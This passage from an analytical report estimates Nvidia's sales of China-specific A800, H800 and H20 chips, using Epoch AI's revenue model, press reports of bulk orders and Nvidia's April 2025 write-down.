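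4. Draw random values for the uncertain inputs, calculate the number of chips, and repeat many times. The median becomes the central count, and the 5th and 95th percentiles become the 90% interval.
5. Convert fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that Nvidia sold chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter.

The interval is wide because the count changes a lot even when the H20 share and price stay close to their central values. Two hypothetical draws for FY2025 show this, both after removing 3% for software and rented computing. A 14% share and a price of $11,000 give 1.26 million units, while a 12% share and a price of $13,500 give 0.88 million.

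Epoch AI publishes medians and intervals for each quarter. The table adds them up.

| Chip | Central count | Sum of 5th percentiles | Sum of 95th percentiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800 | 121,077 | 93,000 | 158,000 |
| H800 | 116,423 | 94,000 | 144,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,352 | 1,185,000 | 1,892,000 |

Adding the endpoints of the quarterly intervals gives a true 90% interval for the total only if the errors all go in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel and the interval for the total would be narrower. Here they are probably closer to moving together than to being independent, because a wrong price for 2024 affects every quarter of that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves many figures unrounded because unrounded figures add up slightly more accurately, and it warns against reading them as precise.

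The H20 interval is also too narrow because it understates the uncertainty in the chip's share of compute revenue. In each quarter of 2024, the interval's upper end is about 1.7 times its lower end. If the price range is itself a 90% interval, price alone accounts for a ratio of 1.5. The remaining uncertainty corresponds to an H20 share of roughly 11% to 15.5% of compute revenue. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a wider range, since the previous section calculated H20 revenue of $9.9 billion to $17.8 billion for FY2025, or about 10% to 17% of compute revenue.

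#### Checks and revisions

Epoch AI can check part of its model against Nvidia's own totals. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed sales of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the same period were 4.3 million, which is 8% too high, and 2.54 million, which is 15% too low. Huang's totals exclude China, so the comparison supports the general method and shows roughly how accurate it is, but doesn't test the H20's price or share.

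The check did affect the assumed prices of other chips. Epoch AI reports finding in January 2026 that its code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made its counts too low. Correcting the error pushed the H100 and H200 total above Nvidia's disclosed figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the cumulative count for those two chips almost unchanged. Nvidia has not disclosed an H20 total that could prompt a similar adjustment.

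The counts in the table come from a run on 28 January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a later update of the sales dataset, on 24 November 2026, so any quoted count should include its run date. Individual rows may not be comparable with those in a download from before late January 2026, because some of the older rows covered fiscal quarters, half-years or whole years.

### Reproducing the H20 count by hand

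At Epoch AI's central prices, H20 revenue of $13.3 billion in FY2025 equals 1.09 million chips, and the next quarter's $4.6 billion equals 0.40 million. The total of 1.49 million is almost exactly Epoch AI's count.

The match is partly luck. Epoch AI spreads sales evenly over the days of each fiscal quarter, so its calendar-quarter counts can be converted back to fiscal quarters. It lists 17,168 H20s for July to September 2025 and none after that. If all of them belong to the 27 days of July that fell in Nvidia's second fiscal quarter, the same daily rate over the full 91 days gives about 58,000. This method gives the following split, in millions of chips.

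| Period | By hand | Implied by Epoch AI's counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FY2025 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.49 | 1.50 |

Epoch AI's figures for the first two periods are lower, at least partly because it removes software and rented computing from revenue. The difference is almost the same size as the 58,000 chips in the last period, when Nvidia sold no H20s to China. Epoch AI acknowledges that a customer outside China bought about $500 million of H20s in the last quarter of sales, but treats the effect as negligible. Those chips make up 3% or 4% of the H20 count, which is small compared with the uncertainty in price, but a count of H20s sold to China should exclude them. Excluding them lowers Epoch AI's figure to about 1.44 million.

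The quarterly breakdown is less reliable than the total. Epoch AI's estimate of 139,117 H20s for the first three months of 2024 implies about 201,000 for the fiscal quarter to 28 April, worth $2.45 billion at the central price. The Irish Times reports that Nvidia's entire China revenue for that quarter, including gaming cards, was $2.5 billion. That figure may exclude some H20s invoiced to Chinese companies' addresses abroad, but the estimate still looks too high, especially since South China Morning Post reported that the H20 became widely available in China only in April.

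The likely cause is that the model applies roughly the same 13% share throughout the year. If 13% is right on average, the estimates for later quarters must be too low. Patel forecast in May 2024 that close to a million H20s would ship in the second half of the year, while Epoch AI estimates about 600,000 for the same period. Because his figure was only a forecast, it doesn't show that the annual total is wrong, but it is consistent with sales starting slowly that year.

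### A800s and H800s

The A800 and H800 counts also depend on how the two chips' combined revenue is divided. Epoch AI inferred both counts from Chinese customers' purchases in the period.

The combined revenue is easier to estimate. At a 19% share, China accounted for about $4.5 billion of compute revenue in the first three quarters of FY2024. The A800 was also on sale in the last quarter of FY2023. Compute revenue averaged $2.8 billion a quarter that year, so a 19% share adds about $0.5 billion, bringing the total to $5.0 billion. Multiplying Epoch AI's unit counts by its central prices gives $4.9 billion, 30% of it from A800s.

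The next table holds revenue at $4.9 billion and changes only the A800's share of it, using $12,200 per A800 and $29,600 per H800.

| A800 share of revenue | A800s | H800s | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80,000 | 132,000 | 213,000 |
| 30% | 120,000 | 116,000 | 236,000 |
| 50% | 201,000 | 83,000 | 284,000 |

Raising the A800 share of revenue from 20% to 50% increases the total number of chips by a third, with revenue unchanged, because every $100 million moved from H800s to A800s removes about 3,400 H800s and adds about 8,200 A800s. The same shift lowers total computing power, measured in H100e, by about 7%, because a dollar spent on A800s buys less of it.

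Epoch AI estimates that A800 sales stayed between 26,000 and 29,000 a quarter from late 2022 to September 2023, while H800 sales rose from 7,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third. That is a reasonable pattern for a new chip replacing an old one. But Epoch AI estimates only about 93,000 A800 sales for all of 2023, and Malay Mail reported an order of about 100,000 for delivery that year to just four companies. If Nvidia filled most of that order and sold A800s to anyone else, the A800's share was probably above 30%. The 50% row is less likely than the 30% row, but it can't be ruled out.

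### Other data-center chips sold in China

Nvidia's China-specific line also included the L20 and L2, which these counts leave out. Patel and colleagues described both alongside the H20 in November 2023. Three months later, according to Asia Financial, Reuters could not establish whether Nvidia had started selling either the L20 or the L2. Epoch AI's dataset has no entry for them, and its model in effect assigns all the China compute revenue it estimates to the H20. The model therefore counts any L20 or L2 sales within that revenue as H20 sales, and each $1 billion of them would add 82,000 H20s that Nvidia never sold.

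A similar problem affects 2023. Epoch AI sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-center chip, to zero for lack of information, but cites one analyst's forecast of $2 billion to $3 billion for that year. If China accounted for 19% of that, L40s would make up $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion of the revenue assigned to the A800 and H800, or about a tenth. In both periods, misassigning revenue this way would probably understate the total number of Nvidia data-center chips, since lower-grade chips tend to be cheaper.

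### Which assumptions move the total most

The base case is the hand calculation's estimate of 1.49 million H20s, 120,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, a total of 1.73 million China-specific chips. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Base value | Alternatives | Change in total count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 share of FY2025 compute revenue | 13% | 17.4% or 9.7% | +369,000 or −279,000 |
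| H20 price, FY2025 | $12,200 | $10,000 or $15,000 | +240,000 or −203,000 |
| H20 price, quarter to April 2025 | $11,400 | $10,000 or $13,000 | +56,000 or −50,000 |
| Server parts in H20 revenue | None | 10% | −149,000 |
| L20s and L2s in FY2025 H20 revenue | None | 5% | −55,000 |
| Software and rented computing in FY2025 compute revenue | None | 3% | −33,000 |
| A800 share of A800 and H800 revenue | 30% | 50% or 20% | +47,000 or −24,000 |
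| China share, A800 and H800 period | 19% | 21% or 17% | +25,000 or −25,000 |
| A800 price | $12,200 | $10,000 or $15,000 | +27,000 or −22,000 |
| H800 price | $29,600 | $25,000 or $35,000 | +21,000 or −18,000 |

The alternatives for the H20's share come from the previous section's two ways of assigning revenue to China. The 5% for L20s and L2s and the 17% and 21% China shares are illustrative figures without direct evidence.

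The total depends far more on the H20's share and price in FY2025 than on anything about the A800 or H800. Even the 50% A800 split changes the total by less than 3%. More research on 2023 street prices would therefore barely improve the count, but disclosure of H20 revenue for FY2025 would remove its largest source of error.

The changes can't be added together, because share and price multiply. With $17.8 billion of H20 revenue in FY2025 and a price of $10,000, Nvidia would have sold 1.78 million H20s. Adding the two separate changes to the base figure gives only 1.70 million. At the low end, $9.9 billion of revenue and a price of $15,000 give 660,000. Each combination requires two unlikely values at once, so a sensible 90% interval for FY2025 lies between these two totals. The server row also overlaps with the price rows, since Epoch AI widened its price ranges partly to cover the server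 premium. Using a $15,000 price and then removing another 10% for server parts would count some of the premium twice.

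## Reading reported orders from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba

Press reports of bulk orders are useful for checking a revenue estimate, since they can show which chip customers wanted, what they agreed to pay and when they expected delivery. They also give a number of chips or a sum in dollars directly, without relying on the uncertain shares and prices in the revenue calculation. But orders can't be counted as sales, because Nvidia's Chinese customers have repeatedly ordered far more chips than they received.

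### Six questions about an order report

1. Who is the source? Find the outlet that first published the figure and see how many people it relied on, since dozens of articles may repeat one conversation. A company's own filing is better evidence than an unnamed person.
2. What did the buyers order? Note the model, the number of chips and whether the dollar figure covers chips or complete servers.
3. When was delivery due? Split the order by year, because a rule change can stop the later part.
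4. What price does the report imply? Divide the dollars by the chips and compare the result with other prices. Epoch AI did this with a report that the cloud company Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is $100,000 per chip, at least twice the usual price even with server racks and networking, so the $40 billion probably covered other things too.
5. Could either side withdraw? A signed contract or a deposit suggests a firm order. Without one, treat the figure as a request.
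6. What happened next? Look for later reports of deliveries, cancellations or new rules, and compare the order with Nvidia's revenue for the delivery period.

Most of the order figures in circulation come from three news reports. The Financial Times reported the 2023 orders in August of that year. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, published in The Information, covered the H20 orders of early 2025. The largest figure comes from Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

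| | 2023 | Early 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers | Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba | Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| Product | About 100,000 A800s, plus other Nvidia chips | H20 | More than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards |
| Value | $1 billion for the A800s, $4 billion for the rest | At least $16 billion | Over $35 billion |
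| Sources | Several people familiar with the matter | Two people with direct knowledge | Two people familiar with the matter |
| Delivery due | A800s in 2023, the rest in 2024 | As soon as possible | From early 2027 |
| Outcome | 2023 part delivered; new export rules stopped most or all of the rest | Up to $4.6 billion sold before the licence requirement | Commercial deliveries not yet due |

### The 2023 orders and the October rules

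Later reporting supports the A800 part of the Financial Times story. World Trade Scanner's *Nvidia’s $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal article from that autumn, reports that Nvidia had already finished the year's deliveries to China. If so, Nvidia filled the A800 order, and Epoch AI's A800 count for 2023 is at least slightly too low.

The other $4 billion is harder to use. Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* quotes the Financial Times as saying that the companies had "purchased" these chips, although delivery wasn't due until 2024. The quoted passage refers to graphics processing units but doesn't name a model. Nvidia responded with a general remark that internet and cloud companies often order equipment many months in advance.

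At Epoch AI's central prices, $4 billion would buy about 135,000 H800s or 328,000 A800s. Epoch AI's count for both chips combined, over their whole time on sale, is about 237,000. Taking "purchased" literally would therefore raise that count by 57% if the chips were all H800s, or by 138% if they were all A800s.

One of the Wall Street Journal's sources put major Chinese companies' orders for 2024 at more than $5 billion. This is probably an updated or broader figure for the orders that the Financial Times had valued at $4 billion, since both reports cover deliveries in 2024 and name mostly the same buyers. Adding the two would give $9 billion, nearly double the likely amount.

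The new export rules were due to take effect in mid-November 2023, and Nvidia was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before then. But on 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that the rules applied immediately to its A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S chips (Fortune, 2023). Any chips Nvidia delivered early are already in its 2023 revenue.

The Wall Street Journal described the rest of the orders as in limbo. Tom's Hardware, citing the Journal in *Nvidia to Re-Allocate $5 Billion Worth of GPUs*, reported both that they were in limbo and that Nvidia had to cancel them and give the chips to other companies. Cancellation is more likely, because Nvidia could no longer ship these chips to China without a licence. Either way, the orders add nothing to a count of chips sold to China, since an order in limbo isn't a sale and any chips Nvidia sold elsewhere belong in another country's total.

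TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #HPC GPU* relays a Chinese publication's 2023 claim that ByteDance alone had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia chips that year, and that a mix of A100s and H800s had gone to its data centers in mainland China. This is easy to confuse with the Financial Times story, in which the $1 billion was for A800s and covered four companies. The reports may describe different purchases, or one may have the chip models wrong. Either way, the 2023 revenue estimate already includes whatever Nvidia delivered.

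### The H20 rush of early 2025

In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had greatly increased their H20 orders, and attributed the increase to demand for the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Fortune also cited analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion, or $12,000 each. It described the $12 billion as part of annual revenue of $60.9 billion, but that was Nvidia's revenue for FY2024, which ended before the H20 went on sale. The H20 made up about 9% of FY2025 revenue of $130.5 billion, rather than the 20% implied by Fortune's figures.

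The Information published its report on 2 April, a week before the US government imposed the licence requirement. Liu reported orders of at least $16 billion in the first three months of the year and linked them to a possible US ban. *Chinese firms place $16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* (Priyanka.G, 2025), a short Reuters summary, describes the two sources as having direct knowledge of the transactions.

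KrASIA carried a later Nikkei Asia report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia for about 1 million H20s, roughly a full year's supply, ideally by the end of May. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion. Nvidia shipped several billion dollars' worth, fewer chips than the companies had requested.

The $12 billion probably makes up most of the $16 billion that The Information reported, since the same three companies were the main buyers in both reports. The other $4 billion would then have come from smaller Chinese customers. Nikkei Asia's figures imply a price of at least about $12,000 per chip, which is within Epoch AI's price range for 2025.

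#### Turning the $16 billion into chips

At Epoch AI's central price of $11,400 per chip, $16 billion would buy 1.40 million H20s. Across its price range, the total would vary from 1.60 million at $10,000 to 1.23 million at $13,000. If the sources were counting the cost of complete servers, the order would have been for only 710,000 to 840,000 chips, based on server prices of $19,000 to $22,400 per chip quoted in May 2024. The Information describes the product as chips, so the next table uses the chip price.

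The order can be compared with Nvidia's results for the quarter to 27 April 2025. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter.

| | Billions of dollars | H20s at $11,400 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders reported for January to March 2025 | At least 16.0 | 1.40 million |
| Sold in the quarter to 27 April | 4.6 | 404,000 |
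| Not shipped in that quarter | 2.5 | 219,000 |
| Expected sales lost in the next quarter | 8.0 | 702,000 |
| Sold and lost together | 15.1 | 1.32 million |

Completed and lost sales together come to within 6% of the reported orders, so The Information's figure is a credible measure of what customers had asked for. The match isn't independent proof, because Nvidia probably based its lost-sales estimate on the same orders that The Information's sources had seen.

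The figures also match more closely than their dates justify. Some of the $4.6 billion probably came from orders placed before January, and some of the $16 billion may have been for delivery after July. At most 29% of the $16 billion therefore became sales, and the share was lower if many of the chips sold that quarter came from older orders.

Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, say the H20 orders were frozen when the licence requirement began. Counting all $16 billion of those orders as sales that quarter would have added 1 million H20s that Nvidia didn't sell, or two-thirds of Epoch AI's count for the chip's entire time on the market.

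### The RTX PRO 5500 orders of 2026

The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card that falls within US export limits. It isn't one of the China-specific data-center chips counted here, but its reported orders are so large that readers may take them as evidence of a recovery in Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China.

At the price Reuters gave, about $11,400 per card, 3 million cards would cost $34.2 billion, and $35 billion would buy about 3.1 million. The number, price and total are therefore consistent, but one of them may have been calculated from the other two.

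Nvidia's ability to supply the cards is much more doubtful. It told customers and partners that it could not guarantee the orders. One of Reuters' sources said partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they requested, and another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. For ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, 5% to 10% would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion.

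Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that Nvidia planned to send early samples in December 2026 and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. A count of 2026 sales should therefore record these orders as zero, or close to zero if Nvidia charges for samples.

Together, Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million cards, twice what Nvidia could produce worldwide. When a seller fills only a fraction of each order, buyers have a reason to ask for more than they need. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive 10% of its order might ask for a million. No direct evidence shows that ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent did this, but the possibility is one reason not to treat 6 million as a measure of demand.

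Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, citing Bloomberg, described the value of the orders as having risen from $35 billion to $70 billion. But Reuters had already reported orders for more than 6 million cards from all Chinese customers, which would cost $68 billion at $11,400 each. The increase probably comes from counting other buyers, not from new orders by the original three companies. The 1% in the title, or some tens of thousands of cards, covers deliveries over the next few months, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 5% to 10% that Reuters' source expected overall.

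Later reports of an order also omit warnings about supply. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article from November, repeats the figures of 3 million cards and $35 billion without mentioning that Nvidia might not be able to deliver the cards.

#### A purchase on the public record

At least one buyer, Tansun Technology, publicly announced its order, a deal for 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s disclosed in October 2026. Tansun is a listed Beijing company that serves banks and leases out computing power. Yicai Global's *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026) estimated the total price at 1.6 to 2.4 billion yuan, based on the prices of similar cards. Tansun made a loss the previous year on revenue of 1.78 billion yuan.

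A public announcement is better evidence of an order than an anonymous remark, but it doesn't guarantee delivery. Tansun warned in a stock-exchange filing that short supply and foreign technology restrictions could delay delivery or reduce quantities (Kwon, 2026, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*).

Beijing can also stop a purchase. In September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing an earlier card, the RTX Pro 6000D, and end their orders for it. Several companies had indicated they would order tens of thousands of the cards. An analyst who had counted those indications as purchases would have had to remove them within weeks.

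### Omdia's estimates by customer

Omdia, a technology research firm, publishes estimates of how many Nvidia chips individual companies buy. These appear in the press alongside order reports but are produced differently. According to *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*, a Financial Times article reposted by Today in the Markets, Omdia combines companies' published capital spending with server shipments and supply chain information. The estimates can include guesses about how a company divides its spending.

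Omdia estimated that in 2023 Tencent bought 50,000 H800s, Baidu 30,000 and Alibaba 25,000, according to Longport's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* gives the same figure for Tencent but calls the chips H100s and treats the customer figures as purchases from a single quarter. The period matters because the three Chinese companies' 105,000 chips are almost twice Epoch AI's H800 estimate for the third quarter of 2023, but just under its total of 116,000 for the chip's whole time on sale.

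Even if 105,000 is an annual figure, it would leave only 11,000 H800s for ByteDance and all other Chinese buyers combined. Either Omdia's estimates are too high or Epoch AI's H800 count is too low. The report of H800 shipments to ByteDance makes it somewhat more likely that Epoch AI's count is too low.

For 2024, Omdia estimated about 230,000 Nvidia chips each for ByteDance and Tencent. News outlets have described these chips in at least three ways:

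- The Financial Times wrote that the companies ordered Nvidia chips "including the H20", which leaves room for other models.
- heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* describes them as H800s and H20s, although Nvidia could no longer ship H800s to China that year without a licence.
- TMTPost's *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (2024) calls them H100s and H200s, which Nvidia also needed a licence to sell to Chinese companies.

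The Financial Times is closest to Omdia, and its description is the most plausible. The outlets also disagree about what Omdia counted. The Financial Times wrote that ByteDance and Tencent "ordered" the chips, while Fortune (2024) reported that they purchased them. Omdia used server shipments, which suggests that it meant to estimate the hardware the companies received, but its count may include some chips still on order.

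The Financial Times article doesn't say whether the 230,000 includes chips installed outside China. Capital spending and server shipments identify the buyer more easily than the location, so the figure probably includes some hardware that ByteDance and Tencent own abroad. It should exclude chips they rent from a foreign cloud company, since those would be part of that company's spending. By itself, the 230,000 is therefore a poor measure of H20s delivered to the mainland, and it can overlap with estimates of Chinese companies' computing abroad.

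#### Comparing Omdia with the H20 total

ByteDance and Tencent's combined 460,000 chips are a little under half of the roughly 1 million Nvidia chips that Blablová and Rahman report as legally delivered to China in 2024. Epoch AI estimates a total of 1.06 million H20s for almost the same period. If all 460,000 chips were H20s, that would leave 600,000 for other buyers.

Omdia's other figures make that remainder look large. Omdia estimated that Nvidia's 12 largest customers bought more than 2 million Hopper chips in 2024, according to *The Register*, as copied in *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*. Its estimates for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle add up to 1.2 million, and ByteDance and Tencent bring that to 1.66 million. If the total was only slightly above 2 million, the other five customers bought about 350,000 between them. Some of those five were probably American.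 CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI computing, added 197,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's and Omdia's estimates can both be right only if several hundred thousand H20s went to Chinese customers too small for Omdia's top 12. That is possible, because Chinese server makers and cloud companies sell to many smaller firms. But the gap between the estimates could also mean that Epoch AI's H20 count is too high or that Omdia missed chips that ByteDance and Tencent bought through other companies, and Omdia's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

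### How order reports inflate a count

The simplest mistake is to count an order and its delivery as separate purchases. Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter amounts to about 404,000 chips at $11,400 each. Adding the $16 billion of H20 orders raises the total to $20.6 billion, or 1.81 million chips. Adding Nikkei Asia's $12 billion would raise it to $32.6 billion, although all three figures may describe largely the same chips. Before adding two reports, an analyst should check whether they could cover the same buyers, models and delivery dates.

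Orders placed through server makers can also be counted twice. Suppose an internet company orders 1,000 eight-chip servers, and the server maker then orders 8,000 H20s from Nvidia. A list that includes both orders would show 16,000 chips. Leased chips can cause the same problem. Tansun's customers include large internet companies, so if one of them rents Tansun's 20,000 cards, the cards could appear once as Tansun's purchase and again as the tenant's computing capacity. A list can avoid this by counting only direct buyers or only final users. Nvidia's revenue doesn't have this problem because the company records each chip only when it makes the first sale.

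Orders placed to beat a ban are also a poor guide to future demand. At the early 2025 pace of $16 billion a quarter, Chinese companies would have bought $64 billion of H20s in a year, or 5.6 million chips, about five times as many as Nvidia sold in all of FY2025. Much of the rush was probably stockpiling, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted about a year's supply within months. DeepSeek's models had also raised demand, but the order figures don't show how much each contributed.

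The 2023 figures have the same problem to a lesser degree. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 57,000 H800s from July to September, which would be 228,000 over a full year at that rate. If Nvidia had started delivering the 2024 orders by then, some of the 57,000 were chips ordered for 2024.

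## What the April 2025 write-down says about unsold H20s

When the US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion write-down, an accounting charge for inventory and purchase commitments whose cost it no longer expected to recover. It also disclosed the dollar value of its H20 sales that quarter and how much it expected to lose. The sales figure gives the most reliable H20 count available, accurate to within about 15%. A count based on the write-down is much less reliable because more than half of the charge covers parts and production that Nvidia had ordered but not yet received.

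### What Nvidia disclosed

On 15 April, Nvidia (2025) told investors to expect a charge of "up to approximately $5.5 billion". On 28 May, Nvidia (2025) published the actual charge with its results, along with its H20 sales and the sales it had missed. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August reported what had happened to some of the stock.

| Disclosed | Amount | What it measures | Valued at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
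| 15 April | Up to about $5.5 billion | Expected charge for H20 stock, purchase commitments and related reserves | Cost |
| 28 May | $4.5 billion | Actual charge | Cost |
| 28 May | $4.6 billion | H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April | Selling price |
| 28 May | $2.5 billion | H20s that Nvidia could not ship in the same quarter | Selling price |
| 28 May | About $8.0 billion | H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in the quarter to 27 July | Selling price |
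| 27 August | About $650 million | H20 sales to a customer outside China in the quarter to 27 July | Selling price |
| 27 August | $180 million | Part of the charge that Nvidia reversed because of that sale | Cost |

The $4.6 billion in sales and the $4.5 billion charge are close only by coincidence. Nvidia recorded the charge as a cost, which reduced profit but not revenue, so subtracting it from H20 revenue would understate sales. Excluding items such as stock-based pay, Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 61.0%, and would have been 71.3% without the charge.

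### Why the figures can't be added together

Nvidia records a sold chip as revenue at its selling price, but the charge for a written-down chip is based on what Nvidia paid to make it, which is much less. The charge can also cover chips that haven't been made yet, if Nvidia has promised to buy parts for them.

The next table follows four hypothetical H20s, each with a selling price of $11,400 and a full production cost of $4,000.

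| The chip on 9 April | In sales | In missed sales | In the charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shipped in March | $11,400 | – | – |
| Finished, due for delivery in late April | – | $11,400 | $4,000 |
| Due in June; Nvidia has promised to buy $1,500 of memory for it | – | $11,400 | $1,500 |
| Due in September; half built at a cost of $2,500 | – | – | $2,500 |

Nvidia sold one of these chips. Adding all the amounts gives $42,200, which looks like 3.7 chips at $11,400 each, because the second and third chips are counted twice, once as a missed sale and once in the charge.

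Making the same mistake with the real figures would mean adding $4.6 billion, $2.5 billion, $8.0 billion and $4.5 billion to get $19.6 billion. At $11,400 each, that is 1.72 million H20s, more than four times what Nvidia sold in the quarter.

Nvidia's actual charge of $4.5 billion consisted of $1.9 billion for H20 inventory it already held and $2.6 billion for purchase obligations, which are commitments to pay suppliers for parts or production not yet received. Press reports often missed this distinction. Fortune (2025) described the whole charge as a write-down on chips that would go undelivered, and McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant*, called it a charge to Nvidia's inventory. The $1.9 billion covers more than finished chips, since a chipmaker's inventory also includes raw materials and partly built products.

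The charge and the missed sales overlap but may not cover the same chips. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress tied the charge to orders received before 9 April. The missed sales stop at the end of July, and Nvidia may have bought parts for orders due later, as with the fourth chip in the table.

### Chips sold and sales missed

Selling-price figures convert to chips by simple division. The table uses Epoch AI's price range for 2025 and its central price of $11,400.

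| | Billions of dollars | Chips at $13,000 | Chips at $11,400 | Chips at $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold before 9 April | 4.6 | 354,000 | 404,000 | 460,000 |
| Not shipped from 9 to 27 April | 2.5 | 192,000 | 219,000 | 250,000 |
| Expected losses in the next quarter | 8.0 | 615,000 | 702,000 | 800,000 |
| Missed sales together | 10.5 | 808,000 | 921,000 | 1,050,000 |

In the first row, rounding to the nearest $0.1 billion changes the count by at most about 4,000 chips. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the price and how much of the revenue paid for server parts.

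Any sales of those H20s outside China in the quarter were probably small, because Kress said in May that the chip had no market elsewhere. Nvidia did not say, however, that all of them went to China.

In May she also said that US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the H100, H200 and Blackwell revenue billed to Singapore, a list that left out the H20. Three months later, on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she applied the same 99% to all Data Center compute revenue billed there, in a quarter with no H20 sales to Chinese customers. The change in wording fits the earlier inference that Nvidia billed many H20s to Chinese companies' addresses abroad, but it doesn't prove it. An estimate that starts from the $4.6 billion doesn't depend on the answer, because that figure includes H20s wherever Nvidia sent the invoice.

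#### The pace of deliveries

Nvidia made all $4.6 billion of its H20 sales in the first 72 days of the quarter, before 9 April, at an average of $64 million a day. The $2.5 billion of H20s it could not ship was due in the remaining 19 days, at an average of $132 million a day. Nvidia had therefore planned to double its daily sales over those 19 days, which makes sense if customers were rushing to get chips before a ban.

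At an even pace over those 72 days, about $0.5 billion of the sales would fall in April. If sales were speeding up before 9 April, that figure is too low, and a count by calendar quarter should move some H20s from January–March to April–June. This would not change the total for Nvidia's fiscal quarter.

#### What the missed sales can show

The $2.5 billion is the better of the two figures for missed sales because it covers a period that had already ended when Nvidia reported it. The $8.0 billion is part of a forecast that Nvidia made one month into the next quarter. Nvidia never delivered those chips, so the forecast went untested, and some buyers might have delayed or cancelled.

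Even so, the figures give some indication of demand and planned supply. Nvidia expected to sell $7.1 billion of H20s in the first quarter and about $8 billion in the second. The total of about $15 billion is more than the $13.3 billion that Epoch AI's 13% share implies for all of FY2025. But part of it came from rush orders, so it is a poor guide to normal demand.

The 921,000 missed chips should not be counted as sales. Adding them to Epoch AI's figure of about 1.44 million H20s sold to China would inflate it by 64%. China did not simply receive them later, either, since Nvidia earned only about $60 million in FY2026 under the H20 licences that followed.

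### Why the charge fell by $1 billion

Nvidia's explanation is that it could reuse certain materials. Some H20 parts may have suited the other Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, but Nvidia has not said which materials it reused. Kress reported higher H100 and H200 shipments in the July quarter, which fits this explanation, but strong demand could have raised shipments without any H20 parts.

Part of the difference may also come from how Nvidia worded the April estimate. Nvidia said the charges would be "up to" $5.5 billion, which was a ceiling, and it gave that figure only six days after learning of the licence requirement. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, by Nellis and Freifeld, left out "up to" and reported that Nvidia would take $5.5 billion in charges, which made the estimate seem more definite than it was.

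Nvidia had no grace period for selling its H20 stock, and all its H20 sales in the quarter came before the requirement, so the missing $1 billion is not evidence of late H20 sales to China. If Nvidia put parts intended for H20s into other products, those products belong in the count for whichever country bought them.

### How many chips the charge could represent

Estimating how many chips the charge covers requires the production cost of an H20, which Nvidia has never published. Two pieces of evidence suggest it is a little under 30% of the selling price. Nvidia's gross margin before the charge was 71.3%, so its production costs averaged 28.7% of revenue. In August, Nvidia also disclosed that it had reversed $180 million of the charge after selling $650 million of H20s. If it had previously written off the full cost of those chips, they cost 28% of their selling price, or about $3,200 each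 at a price of $11,400.

The true cost was probably higher, because the company-wide average includes chips with much better margins than the H20, which sold for about half the price of an H100 but had more memory. The $180 million could also understate the cost of the chips in that sale, since Nvidia may have written off only part of that cost or spent more on finishing the chips before delivery.

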